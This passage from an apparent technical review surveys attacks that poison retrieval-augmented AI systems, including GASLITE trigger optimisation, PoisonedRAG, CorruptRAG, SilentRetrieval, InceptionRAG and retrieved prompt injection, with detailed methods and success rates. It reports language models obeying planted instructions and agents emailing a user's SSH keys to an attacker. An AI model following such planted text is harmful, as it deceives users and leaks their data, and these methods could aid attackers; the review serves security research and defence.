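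The passage with the highest average score across queries doesn't always reach the top k for the most queries. Suppose two query embeddings are at right angles, and a planted passage needs a score above 0.80 to reach the top k for either query. A passage halfway between them scores 0.71 for both, so it reaches the top k for neither. A passage that matches one query exactly scores 1 for that query and 0 for the other, so it reaches the top k for one query even though its average is only 0.50. With two passages, each matching one query, the attacker can reach the top k for both.

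An attacker with several passages therefore divides the sample queries into groups with k-means and builds one passage per group. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method can find it efficiently in every case. In their simulations, k-means usually did better than other clustering methods and better than greedy methods that needed access to the collection.

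### Finding the words

Like HotFlip, GASLITE uses gradients to estimate which tokens would raise the score, then checks the best candidates. It runs for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Make 50 copies of the trigger, change one random token in each, and average the gradients.
2. Pick 20 of the trigger's 100 positions at random.
3. At the first position, compute the real scores of the 128 tokens with the best estimates, and keep the best.
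4. Move to the next position with the improved trigger, and repeat until all 20 are done.

Averaging makes the estimates depend less on the trigger's current wording. GASLITE can also make up to 20 swaps per round, while HotFlip makes at most one.

GASLITE also rejects candidates whose tokens would change when the attacker publishes them as text and the model splits that text again. If the search joins "se", "rc" and "itia", for instance, the model may split the resulting text into "ser", "cit" and "ia", which have a different vector. Zhong and colleagues' code has no such check.

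Ben-Tov and Sharif measured what each part of the method contributes by attacking the E5 model with one passage about Harry Potter. The full method succeeded on 84.6% of the attacker's own sample queries. The rate was 80.7% with one swap per round, 74.4% without the text check and 71.2% without gradient averaging. When they removed gradient averaging and also scored every query separately, the rate fell to 7.2%. Scoring queries separately gives the same result as using their average vector, so most of the last drop probably comes from slower computation.

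Across three topics, adding a message before the trigger lowered the success rate only slightly, from 58.7% of queries to 52.6%. Zhong and colleagues' slogan lowered it much more, perhaps because the slogan was unrelated to most of the queries. A message about Harry Potter already has something in common with questions about him.

### One query, one topic and all queries

The main tests used MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages and measured how often a planted passage reached the top ten. In the easiest test, the attacker knew the exact query and planted one passage, a poisoning rate of about 0.00001%. GASLITE's passage ranked first every time on all nine models. The message alone never reached the top ten, but adding the query to it got it there for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model.

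For the topic test, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight nouns, including "Potter", "vaccine" and "mortgage", and collected the queries containing each one, which numbered between 116 and 494 per noun. The attacker saw half of these queries, and the attack was tested on the other half. In the last test, which covered queries on any subject, the attacker had 25,000 sample queries and planted 100 passages, a poisoning rate of about 0.001%.

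| Model | Similarity | One topic, 1 passage | One topic, 10 passages | All queries, 100 passages | All queries, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
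| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

On six of the nine models, ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on a topic. They reached the top 100 for nearly all queries on every model, so a system that passes its top 100 candidates to a reranker would almost always include one of these passages.

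The topics were probably narrower than real ones, because every query contained the chosen noun. The test left out, for example, questions about Voldemort that didn't mention Potter. But the attack doesn't seem to need queries that closely resemble the samples. On the 30% of test queries least like the samples, the success rate fell from 64% to 57% for "iPhone" and from 72% to 59% for "mortgage". An attacker without real queries can have a language model write some, and these sometimes worked about as well as real ones.

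Ben-Tov and Sharif report that ten GASLITE passages succeeded on an average of 61% of topic queries, although the figures in the table average 64%. Zhong and colleagues' attack succeeded on 16%, and a message followed by sample queries succeeded on 1%. This comparison was a harder test of the older attack than the original one. In the original test on Natural Questions, 50 passages reached the top 20 for most queries with Contriever-MS. In the newer test, 100 passages reached the top ten for only 3.9%, but they had to carry an unrelated message and still work after conversion to text.

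The table's last column helps explain why models differ. Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an attacker who could place vectors exactly at the centres of the query groups, without finding text that produces them. Even this attacker succeeded on only about 1% of queries with MiniLM and aMPNet, so a better search for words would hardly help. With Arctic, the ideal vectors succeeded on 81.1% of queries and the real passages on 18.6%. Arctic's resistance therefore depends much more on the difficulty of finding the right text, and a better optimiser could weaken it.

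The topic attack also worked against newer models. Ten passages succeeded on 53.5% of queries with GTE-ModernBERT, 43.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model and 20.3% with Stella, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found low success rates for large retrievers, but they attacked all queries at once, so their results may not predict how well an attack on a single topic would work. With E5, the success rate was 9.5% for attacks on all queries and 70.4% for attacks on a topic.

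### A chat program and a fictional phone

Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked OpenWebUI, a popular open-source chat program that answers questions from documents its user uploads. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter books, with ten passages planted at random places in the first. The program used its default retriever, MiniLM, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. They reused the passages from the MS MARCO test without adapting them to the books or to the way the program splits documents.

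For 20 questions about Harry's character, the program retrieved the planted message among its top three passages 65% of the time, and 35% of the answers were negative about him. When the books contained the message without triggers, the figures were 5% and 0%. MiniLM had been one of the most resistant models, but the message had far less competition from a few books than from 8.8 million passages. The questions also suited the attack. One was whether Harry is egotistic, and the message described him as self-absorbed. The answer to that question counted as negative even though it attributed the view to the retrieved text and added that opinions vary.

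The second test had more competition. The researchers invented a phone brand and planted ten passages about it in MS MARCO, along with 200 promoting real brands. With E5 as the retriever, the invented brand reached the top ten for 76.2% of unseen questions about buying a phone, whereas ten plain copies of its advertisement never did. The real brands lost little visibility. The iPhone, for example, appeared in the top ten for 75.0% of questions, down from 77.5%.

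### Vector length

Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that some models resist poisoning better partly because of the similarity formula they use. In the background example, the query is (0.6, 0.8) and the best genuine passage scores 0.96. A planted passage with the vector (0, 2) scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.60 under the dot product and wins. Cosine similarity divides this by the vector's length of 2, so the score falls to 0.80 and the genuine passage stays first.

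The two Contriever models fit this explanation. In the test with a known query, GASLITE's passages scored 3.45 on average with Contriever, while a message with the query added scored 1.41. Limiting vector length also weakens the attacks, which is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between models. Zhong and colleagues nearly stopped their attack on Contriever by capping vector length. When Ben-Tov and Sharif made GASLITE avoid long vectors to pass a length filter, its success rate on Contriever-MS fell from nearly 100% to 9.6%.

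The similarity formula doesn't explain the rest of the table, because Arctic and E5 use cosine similarity but were easier to attack than ANCE and mMPNet, which use the dot product. ANCE ends with a normalisation step that probably keeps all its vectors at nearly the same length, so an attacker can gain little from longer ones. The closest to a controlled comparison is mMPNet against aMPNet, which share a base model. With ten passages, mMPNet, the dot-product version, was about twice as easy to attack (55.6% against 26.5%), but the two models also differ in how they were trained and how they combine token vectors.

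### Crowded vectors

Another suggested cause is anisotropy, the crowding of a model's vectors in one direction. Researchers usually measure it by the average cosine similarity of random pairs of texts. If vectors of 768 numbers pointed evenly in all directions, most pairs would score within a few hundredths of zero. In the known-query test, the average similarity between a query and an unrelated message was 0.69 with E5, 0.40 with GTR-T5, 0.17 with Arctic, 0.02 with MiniLM and 0.00 with aMPNet.

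Ben-Tov and Sharif found that models with more crowded vectors tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that when queries are more spread out, an attacker needs more passages to reach them. However, crowding also raises the scores of genuine passages, and ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

A constructed example shows how crowding could still help an attacker. Take a model whose vectors have length 1, add the same extra entry, 2, to every vector, and rescale them to length 1. A cosine of c between two texts becomes (4 + c)/5, so unrelated texts now score 0.80 instead of 0. The passages stay in the same order; for example, 0.96 becomes 0.992 and 0.80 becomes 0.96. But a vector that contains only the shared entry now scores 0.89 for every query, which beats any passage whose original cosine was below 0.47. Crowding creates a direction fairly close to everything, and an attacker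 gains if some text has a vector near it.

The strength of the link varies between studies. For the five cosine models above, the correlation between the unrelated-text scores and the success of one passage on a topic is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with so few models. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 (p < 0.01) between average cosine and poisoning success on MS MARCO, across seven retrievers. That correlation mostly reflects a gap between two groups of retrievers, since the success rate was between 6% and 10% for three of them and below 1% for the other four.

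*MemPoison* (2026), which attacks the stored memories of AI agents, also reports that crowded models tend to be easier to attack. It found E5 more vulnerable and aMPNet less so, in line with GASLITE's results. The results may agree partly because both studies tested the same models.

These correlations don't show that crowding causes the weakness, because the models also differ in training data, architecture and size. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the question of cause to future work. A better test is to change the crowding within one model. Li and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out, which cut the average cosine similarity on a set of financial texts from 0.80 to 0.14 without making search worse. The model became no more reliable on misspelled or reworded queries, which casts doubt on crowding as a general cause of fragility. They report no poisoning results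 for this model, so the experiment doesn't settle whether crowding helps poisoning.

### Hubs

A hub is a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of very many others. GASLITE in effect tries to create one, because it aims for the centre of a group of queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes planted hubs as appearing in the results for 20% to 50% of queries or more, compared with 2% to 5% for normal documents. The range for normal documents can only apply to small collections. If each search returns ten results, the average document in a collection of more than 500 appears for less than 2% of queries.

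Hubs also form without an attacker. According to *HypRAG* (2026), documents near the centre of the embeddings are fairly close to everything, so a search can return them whatever the query.

The reason is partly geometric. If vectors scatter around a centre at an average squared distance of V, the squared distance between two random vectors averages 2V, so a typical vector is closer to the centre than to another random vector. In two dimensions, with many vectors, some neighbour will usually be closer still, but in hundreds of dimensions distances vary much less, so the centre can be closer than every stored vector.

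Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, tested this by planting vectors at the centres of thousands of k-means groups. Their attacker can tamper with stored vectors, for example in a public dataset that includes them, so they didn't have to find text to match each vector. The planted vectors amounted to about 1% of the collection, far more than GASLITE plants. Under cosine similarity, at least one planted vector reached the top ten for 90% to 94% of HotpotQA queries and 46% to 72% of MS MARCO queries, depending on the model.

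These results also support the explanation based on vector length. With cosine similarity, Contriever was no longer unusually vulnerable. The attack succeeded on 72.6% of Natural Questions queries with Contriever and 80.3% with BGE, another small retriever.

In their new theory, Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger anisotropy makes a hub harder to maintain, which seems to contradict Ben-Tov and Sharif. But Li, Zhou and colleagues measure how unevenly the vectors vary around their average, while the average cosine largely reflects how far that average is from zero. A model's vectors can share a large common part and still vary evenly around it, and both properties would help the attacker. Li and colleagues also tried a measure of even variation. On all three datasets, models whose vectors varied more evenly tended to be easier to poison, as the new theory predicts, but none of the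 correlations was statistically significant.

Topic hubs may also affect queries outside their topic. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) tested screening new texts for hubs before they enter a collection, and found no benefit in refining the screening by subject. This is likely because a passage aimed at one subject is also unusually close to queries on others. Genuine texts on one subject also crowd together, which can make such screening harder. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that no check at this stage can separate genuine texts from coordinated planted passages without rejecting too many of the genuine ones.

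The most direct evidence that a central position matters comes from removing it. Li, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average vector from every vector and rescaled the results to length 1. In the constructed example above, this would remove the shared entry and therefore the planted vector's advantage. In their test with Contriever on HotpotQA, the change cut the planted vectors' share of top-ten places from 77.0% to 1.7%. It also damaged ordinary search, leaving recall in the top ten at 58.7%. The researchers did not redesign the planted vectors for the new scoring, so an attacker who knew about the change might do better.

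## From a planted passage to a false answer

To make a question-answering system repeat a particular falsehood, an attacker needs a passage that ranks high enough to be retrieved and then leads the language model to give the false answer. Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG to produce such passages. They planted five per target question in collections of millions, and in most of their tests the system gave the attacker's answer to about 90% or more of the questions.

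### Two conditions and two pieces of text

To produce a false answer, a planted passage has to meet two conditions. The retriever must return it among the top k passages for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the language model must give the attacker's answer when the passage is in its input (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues check the generation condition by giving the model the passage as its only evidence, because a passage that produces the attacker's answer on its own is more likely to produce it when other passages are present.

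These conditions can conflict, since a plain copy of the question meets the first but not the second. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two texts:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

Here S is there to win the ranking, I contains the false answer, and ⊕ means that one text follows the other.

The attacker writes I first, by asking GPT-4 for about 30 words that support the chosen answer. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the text is a false report that Tim Cook left Apple to take the job. The attacker then checks whether a language model gives the false answer when this text is its only evidence. If it doesn't, the attacker asks GPT-4 for another text, for up to 50 attempts. The attacker needed 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset.

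In the black-box version, S is simply the question. Almost any retriever should place a question close to a text that begins with it. In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and uses HotFlip to replace its words, looking for

$$S = \arg\max_{S'} \; \text{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(S' \oplus I)\big)$$

where Q is the question, and f_Q and f_T are the retriever's models for questions and passages. This takes about 26 seconds per passage and turns the readable question into a string of loosely related words. The false text after it stays the same.

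### Results on eight language models

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question. The table gives results for the Contriever retriever. The success rates are ranges across eight language models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna.

| Collection | Passages | Planted share of top five, black-box | Answer success, black-box | Planted share of top five, white-box | Answer success, white-box |
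|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 88–97% | 100% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 93–99% | 100% | 91–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 89–96% | 94% | 74–93% |

Access to the retriever's weights helped little, because passages that copied the question already took nearly every place in the retrieved results. The attack also worked with two other retrievers, Contriever-MS and ANCE, with black-box success rates between 83% and 100% when PaLM 2 was the language model.

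The copied question wasn't always necessary. When Zou and colleagues planted the false texts without it, the attack succeeded on all the HotpotQA questions, 69% of the Natural Questions and 57% of the MS MARCO questions. The planted texts filled 99%, 48% and 36% of the top five places, respectively. Question length may explain the difference, because a text that answers a longer question probably repeats more of its wording. Chang and colleagues counted an average of 17.6 words per question in HotpotQA, 9.2 in Natural Questions and 6.0 in MS MARCO.

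### Why five passages are enough

Five planted passages among millions can determine an answer because they only have to outrank the few genuine passages closest to the question. An encyclopedia rarely restates a question word for word, so a planted passage that opens with the question usually outranks all the genuine ones. Adding unrelated passages to the collection changes little. When Zou and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages, it still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions.

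The system read only five passages, so the planted ones often left no room for genuine evidence. Zou and colleagues measured the effect of this by varying how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. The table shows the black-box success rates.

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
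| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage succeeded about half the time, even against four genuine ones. Many of the genuine passages probably didn't contain the correct answer, because a passage can be on the right subject without answering the question.

If the system reads more passages, the same five planted passages make up a smaller share of the evidence: half of a list of ten, but a tenth of a list of fifty. On HotpotQA, the black-box success rate fell from 99% with five passages to 41% with fifty, which is still high given that only a tenth of the evidence was planted. A longer list also takes more computation to process, and the attacker can respond by planting more passages.

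### What the experiment took for granted

The attacker in these tests chose the questions in advance, and each had a short factual answer, but the attacker didn't need to predict the exact wording. When GPT-4 reworded the questions before the search, the black-box attack still succeeded on 87% of the questions from Natural Questions, 93% from HotpotQA and 79% from MS MARCO. But the retriever returned a planted passage for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted. At five passages per question, an attacker would have to plant 5,000 passages to control the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions.

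The researchers also added the passages directly to their own copies of the collections. To justify assuming that an attacker could do the same to a real collection, they cite an estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents could be maliciously edited. This makes insertion plausible, but they didn't test whether editors would leave in place a paragraph that opened with a question and named the wrong head of OpenAI. The copied question also makes such passages unusually easy to recognise, so a detector tested on them can seem more effective than it would be on less obvious passages.

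The instructions to the language model probably helped the attacker too. They told it to answer from the supplied passages or, if those held no answer, to reply that it didn't know. A model that follows these instructions has little reason to check the passages against what it learned in training.

Systems that do more than read five passages once were harder to fool but still vulnerable. The black-box attack succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions with Self-RAG and 74% to 78% with CRAG, two designs that assess retrieved passages before relying on them. It succeeded on 52% to 72% with an agent, a program in which the language model chooses what to search for and when to stop. None of these tests used a live search product.

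### CorruptRAG: one passage

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider that planting five passages per question takes too many resources and is too conspicuous. They examined 50 questions from Natural Questions, and for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. Five planted passages therefore easily outnumber the genuine evidence. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage designed to make the model disregard the others.

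The passage opens with the question, as in PoisonedRAG. It then mentions the correct answer, describes it as outdated, and presents the false answer as confirmed by recent data. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini rewrites these claims as a short connected text. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

The table compares attacks on Natural Questions in which the attacker plants one passage and the model reads five. The "plain instruction" attack tells the model what to answer.

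| Attack | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 54% | 69% | 52% | 58% |
| Plain instruction | 76% | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 90% | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 94% | 95% | 85% | 93% |

On all three datasets, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions. The retriever already returned PoisonedRAG's single passage for 99% of the questions in the table, so the improvement over PoisonedRAG comes from the generation condition.

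A longer list gives little protection against CorruptRAG, whose success rates stayed about the same when the model read 30 passages instead of five. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried a strengthened version of this defence, which they call correct knowledge expansion. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. Adding genuine passages helps less when the planted passage includes a reason to think they are wrong.

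CorruptRAG's claims about outdated sources are close to being instructions to the model, but a defence against planted instructions may not detect them. A detector based on a language model flagged 95% of the plain instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages.

### SilentRetrieval: fluent text

PoisonedRAG's passages begin with a question or a string of odd words, which readers may notice. *SilentRetrieval* puts the false answer in a passage that reads like the rest of the collection. The attacker copies the genuine passage that ranks first for the target question and has a language model, Llama 2, add a sentence in the same style that contains the false answer.

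The added sentence changes the vector of the whole passage, which can lower its rank. When the attacker added the sentence to an unaltered copy, the passage reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions. SilentRetrieval therefore edits the copy first. It uses the retriever's gradients to replace up to three words at a time, bringing the passage closer to the question, and rejects any change that raises the perplexity above 50. About 95% of genuine passages score below that limit. After these edits, the finished passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and its average perplexity was 32.4, against 28.4 for genuine text.

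The main test planted one passage per question among 361,000 passages from Natural Questions. Contriever retrieved the passages and Llama 2 wrote the answers. The false answer appeared in 68.9% of replies, and GPT-4, used as a judge, classified 57.5% as endorsing it. In 38.9% of cases, the endorsement persisted through three rewordings of the question. When GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B wrote the answers instead, GPT-4 classified between 48.6% and 54.2% of replies as endorsing the false answer.

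Part of the 57.5% may be unrelated to the false claim. The judge still counted 21.3% of replies as successes when the planted passage had been prepared for retrieval but contained no false answer. Zhong and colleagues' meaningless passages scored 38.4% in the same test, although they gave the attacker's answer almost no support in PoisonedRAG's experiments. Differences between attacks are probably more informative here than the absolute rates.

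Even the comparison with PoisonedRAG needs caution, because *SilentRetrieval* may have tested a weaker version of that attack than the original. It reports a 48.2% success rate for PoisonedRAG with one passage, but the passage reached the top ten for only 78.6% of questions. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests, PoisonedRAG's passage reached the top five for at least 99% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset.

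SilentRetrieval works less well in larger collections:

| Passages in the collection | Planted passage in top ten | Replies endorsing the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

With more passages to choose from, the retriever finds better genuine matches for each question. These push some planted passages out of the retrieved list and give the model more evidence against those that remain. But corpus size isn't the only factor, because the attack did better on MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages (54.8%) than on the 5 million from Wikipedia.

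Fluency might also make insertion easier. In a small study of 150 passages, reviewers rated 78% of SilentRetrieval's as likely to survive an editor's check, compared with 12% of Zhong and colleagues'. The researcher didn't submit any of them to a real website.

### InceptionRAG: a false claim in two halves

All the attacks so far put the false answer in a passage about the question, where a filter that examines passages one at a time can look for it. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the claim between two passages so that neither passage alone gives the false answer.

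Suppose the question is which country won the 2018 football World Cup, and the attacker wants the answer "Argentina". One planted passage states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament. The other states that the same team won the 2016 Olympic tournament and the 2018 World Cup. A model that reads both can deduce that Argentina won the World Cup, although neither passage states this directly. The attacker adds the question and its keywords to each passage so that the retriever returns both passages together.

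The model in these tests read ten passages, two of them planted. The attack succeeded on 80% to 85% of questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 83% to 90% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82% to 88% with Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, depending on the dataset. With Gemini, PoisonedRAG using two passages succeeded on 32.3% of questions in Natural Questions, 76.2% in HotpotQA and 51.3% in MS MARCO.

Splitting the claim also helped the attack pass most filters. One filter flags passages that receive an unusual share of the model's attention. With that filter in place, InceptionRAG succeeded on 72.3% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, while the best of three older attacks succeeded on 16.7%. Another filter, RAGDefender, reduced InceptionRAG's success rate to 28.9%.

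The deduction alone is much less effective than these figures suggest. Each passage also ends with a short suffix containing a claim of official authority or an instruction to connect the two facts. Without the suffixes, the success rate with Gemini fell from 88.0% to 42.0% on Natural Questions and from 83.3% to 40.0% on MS MARCO. The suffixes work partly as instructions, so the passages are less innocuous than the Argentina example suggests.

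If a standard pair of suffixes fails, the attacker can also try others on the target system before planting the final version, using up to 25 queries per question in total. With only the standard pair, the success rate on MS MARCO with Gemini was 22.0%, lower than with no suffix, so most of the gain there came from trying alternatives until one worked. The two attacks' success rates measure different kinds of threat because PoisonedRAG's attacker can't query the target system.

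Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, since a weak model may fail to connect the two passages. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time against the small Llama 2 model and 88.0% against Gemini. But these models differ in much more than reasoning, and Grok, which reasons before it answers, was slightly less vulnerable than Gemini on all three datasets.

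Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, from 2025, is the newest model with a success rate reported here. Most of the other results come from GPT-4o or older systems. They are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which could be better at noticing that two sources conflict, but also better at following a chain of planted facts.

### True but one-sided passages

An attacker doesn't always need to plant false statements. Zou and colleagues mention biased product recommendations as a possible aim. If the question is which phone to buy, an attacker could plant accurate praise of one brand and leave out its faults. The retrieval condition stays the same, but the generation condition is probably easier to meet because the question has no single correct answer that genuine passages could use to contradict the planted ones.

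Suppose ten trials have tested a drug, and four found that it works. If the attacker describes those four in passages that open with the patient's question, a system that reads five passages may get four favourable results and one unfavourable. Every sentence is true, so checking each fact wouldn't reveal the problem, and the system would need the number of trials it hadn't read.

The experiments with PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, SilentRetrieval and InceptionRAG count a success when the system gives a chosen wrong answer, so they don't measure this risk. An experiment on one-sided evidence would need a different measure, such as how far the attacker's passages shifted the balance of the answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif pushed an advertisement for an invented phone brand into the top ten for most phone-buying questions, which shows that the retrieval step is feasible, although the advertisement wasn't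 true.

### Getting planted instructions retrieved

A planted passage can also contain instructions for the language model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Chang and colleagues point out that earlier tests often skipped the retrieval step. For example, some had the user ask about the latest email and made the planted email the latest one. In their 2026 USENIX Security study, the planted text had to compete with other documents to be retrieved for ordinary questions, in 11 collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents.

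Without a trigger, the instruction never reached the top five. A command to ignore other sources is unrelated to a question about tax, for example, so its vector is far from the question's. Copying the question in front of the instruction helped, but much less reliably than in PoisonedRAG. On ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments, it worked for only about 20% of queries. PoisonedRAG's false text is already about the question's subject, while an unrelated instruction moves the passage's vector away from the question's.

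Chang and colleagues built optimised triggers by querying the embedding model, and these were more effective. In seven of the collections, triggers of five to ten tokens put the planted text in the top five almost every time. In MS MARCO and ArguAna, about 15 tokens were typically enough to succeed more than 80% of the time.

Whether the attack worked depended more on the similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document than on the size of the collection, which didn't predict success. That similarity is roughly the score the planted text has to beat. In a collection of medical texts where it averaged about 0.64, the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the attack's successes and was as high as 0.82 for its failures. Differences in this similarity could also explain why SilentRetrieval did better on MS MARCO than on a smaller collection from Wikipedia.

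The trigger doesn't have to be at the start of the text, which makes it harder to find and remove. With most embedding models, a trigger optimised for the start still worked more than half the time when the attacker moved it elsewhere. With OpenAI's model, moving it 20 tokens into the text cut its success rate from 80% to almost zero, but a new trigger optimised for the end of the text worked 60% of the time.

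Retrieving a planted passage didn't guarantee that the language model would follow the instruction in it. Chang and colleagues planted an instruction to answer "Yes" to every question and tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. The success rates they report range from 10% to 100% and average about 65%, although they describe the rate as often close to 100%. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable, and larger models were no safer than smaller ones.

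The consequences are more serious when the model can act as well as answer. In another test, several cooperating agents built on GPT-4o had access to a user's email, and the user asked for a summary of messages on a common topic. In about 80% of trials, one planted email got the agents to send the attacker the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The user hadn't opened or mentioned the email. Its trigger only had to make it rank among the genuine messages on that topic.

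## Do rerankers and language-model judges catch what retrieval misses?

A reranker reads the query and each passage together, but it does not reliably demote a planted passage that the retriever let through. In 2020, Song and colleagues showed that an attacker with a BERT reranker's weights could manipulate its rankings. In newer tests without access to the weights, rerankers were often easier to fool than retrievers. Language models that grade relevance rejected the crudest attacks, but they often gave the top score to a relevant passage with an unrelated sentence in it.

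### Copied queries and unrelated sentences

*Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) studied content injection, an attack that needs no optimisation. The attacker copies the query or its keywords into an unrelated passage, or adds an unrelated sentence to a passage that answers the query. The unrelated passages were random web passages or strings of random words.

The tests covered five retrievers, four rerankers and two relevance judges, which are language models that grade how well a passage answers a query. The retrievers ranked each planted passage against all 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO. The rerankers ordered only BM25's top 100 passages plus the planted one. The judges, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 model, scored each passage from 0 to 3. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with ranges across the models of each type.

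| Attack | Retrievers, top five | Rerankers, top five | GPT-4o, score of 3 | Llama 3.1, score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query once, before a random passage | 0.0–18.4% | 8.5–36.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Query three times, before a random passage | 34.0–46.8% | 42.5–61.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Query three times, before random words | 53.4–74.6% | 48.0–72.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unrelated sentence before a relevant passage | 33.2–66.4% | 42.1–74.4% | 53.2% | 22.6% |
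| Unrelated sentence after a relevant passage | 53.8–83.9% | 88.0–97.3% | 30.6% | 17.6% |

Adding one copy of the query to a random passage rarely made the retrievers rank it highly, but it worked more often on the rerankers. This may be partly because the rerankers scored a shorter list chosen by BM25, which probably left out some of the best genuine passages.

The difference was much larger on other collections. When a random passage had one copy of the query placed in front of it, the reranker MonoT5-large ranked it first for 74.6% of financial questions, while the retriever BGE-large did so for 2.8%. For claims about climate change, the rates were 98.9% and 18.1%. Tamber and Lin suggest that claims are easier to exploit than questions, perhaps because a passage that repeats a claim looks like evidence for it.

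If a retriever returns such a passage in 80th place, a reranker like MonoT5-large could move it to the top. But the study tested each model separately, so it doesn't show how often an attack would get through both stages.

Copying only the query's keywords into a text worked less well than copying the full query. Most retrievers and rerankers ranked the query plus random words above the query plus a real passage. A coherent passage's own subject may dilute the effect of the copied words.

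GPT-4o almost never gave a high score to unrelated text that contained a copy of the query, although Marwah Alaofi and colleagues had found in 2024 that GPT-4 sometimes did. But when Tamber and Lin put the query in front of partly relevant passages, which GPT-4o had scored 2, GPT-4o raised 46.0% of them to 3 and lowered about 6%. The same change moved a passage from fifth place to first for 54.6% of queries with BGE-large and 71.1% with MonoT5-large.

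### How bad is one unrelated sentence?

The high success rates for unrelated sentences partly reflect how the test worked. For retrievers and rerankers, the attacker started with the passage the model ranked first, so the altered version could drop a few places and still count as a success. An average MS MARCO passage has 3.5 sentences, so most of the altered text still answered the query.

Getting the altered passage ranked first was much harder, apparently because the unaltered original stayed in the collection. With the unrelated sentence at the start, the rerankers put the altered passage first for at most 7.2% of queries. With it at the end, the rate reached 16.7% for one reranker and 23.1% for one retriever. It's odd that adding an unrelated sentence ever raises a passage's score above the original's.

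An attacker can also have a language model write the relevant passage. GPT-4o wrote passages of about 100 words, and the rerankers ranked the versions with an added sentence first for 25.2% to 54.2% of queries. Much of this increase may have occurred because these versions didn't have to compete with an unaltered original, since the top-five rates rose far less, to between 64.9% and 84.1%.

The judges' scores also need careful interpretation. Their instructions reserve a 3 for passages "dedicated to the query" and allow a 2 if the answer is "hidden amongst extraneous information", so a 2 is the correct score for a passage that begins with an unrelated sentence. GPT-4o gave at least a 2 to 97.9% of such passages, but the clearer error is that 53.2% received a 3. It gave a 3 to 98.6% of the 100-word generated passages.

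Both judges date from 2024 and had to reply with only a number. The study didn't test judges that reason before answering, so its rates may not apply to current models.

Most retrievers and rerankers seem to give more weight to the start of a passage, where a copied query usually helped most and an unrelated sentence did the most harm. With GPT-4o, however, an unrelated sentence did less harm at the start than at the end. Adding a second sentence lowered the success rate on every retriever and reranker, but on GPT-4o it raised the share of 3s from 53.2% to 55.7%.

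On all nine retrievers and rerankers, passages containing a hateful sentence reached the top five more often than those containing a random sentence of similar length. GPT-4o penalised hateful sentences, but it still gave a score of 3 to 41.4% of the passages containing one, compared with 63.1% for random sentences. Larger models were not consistently safer.

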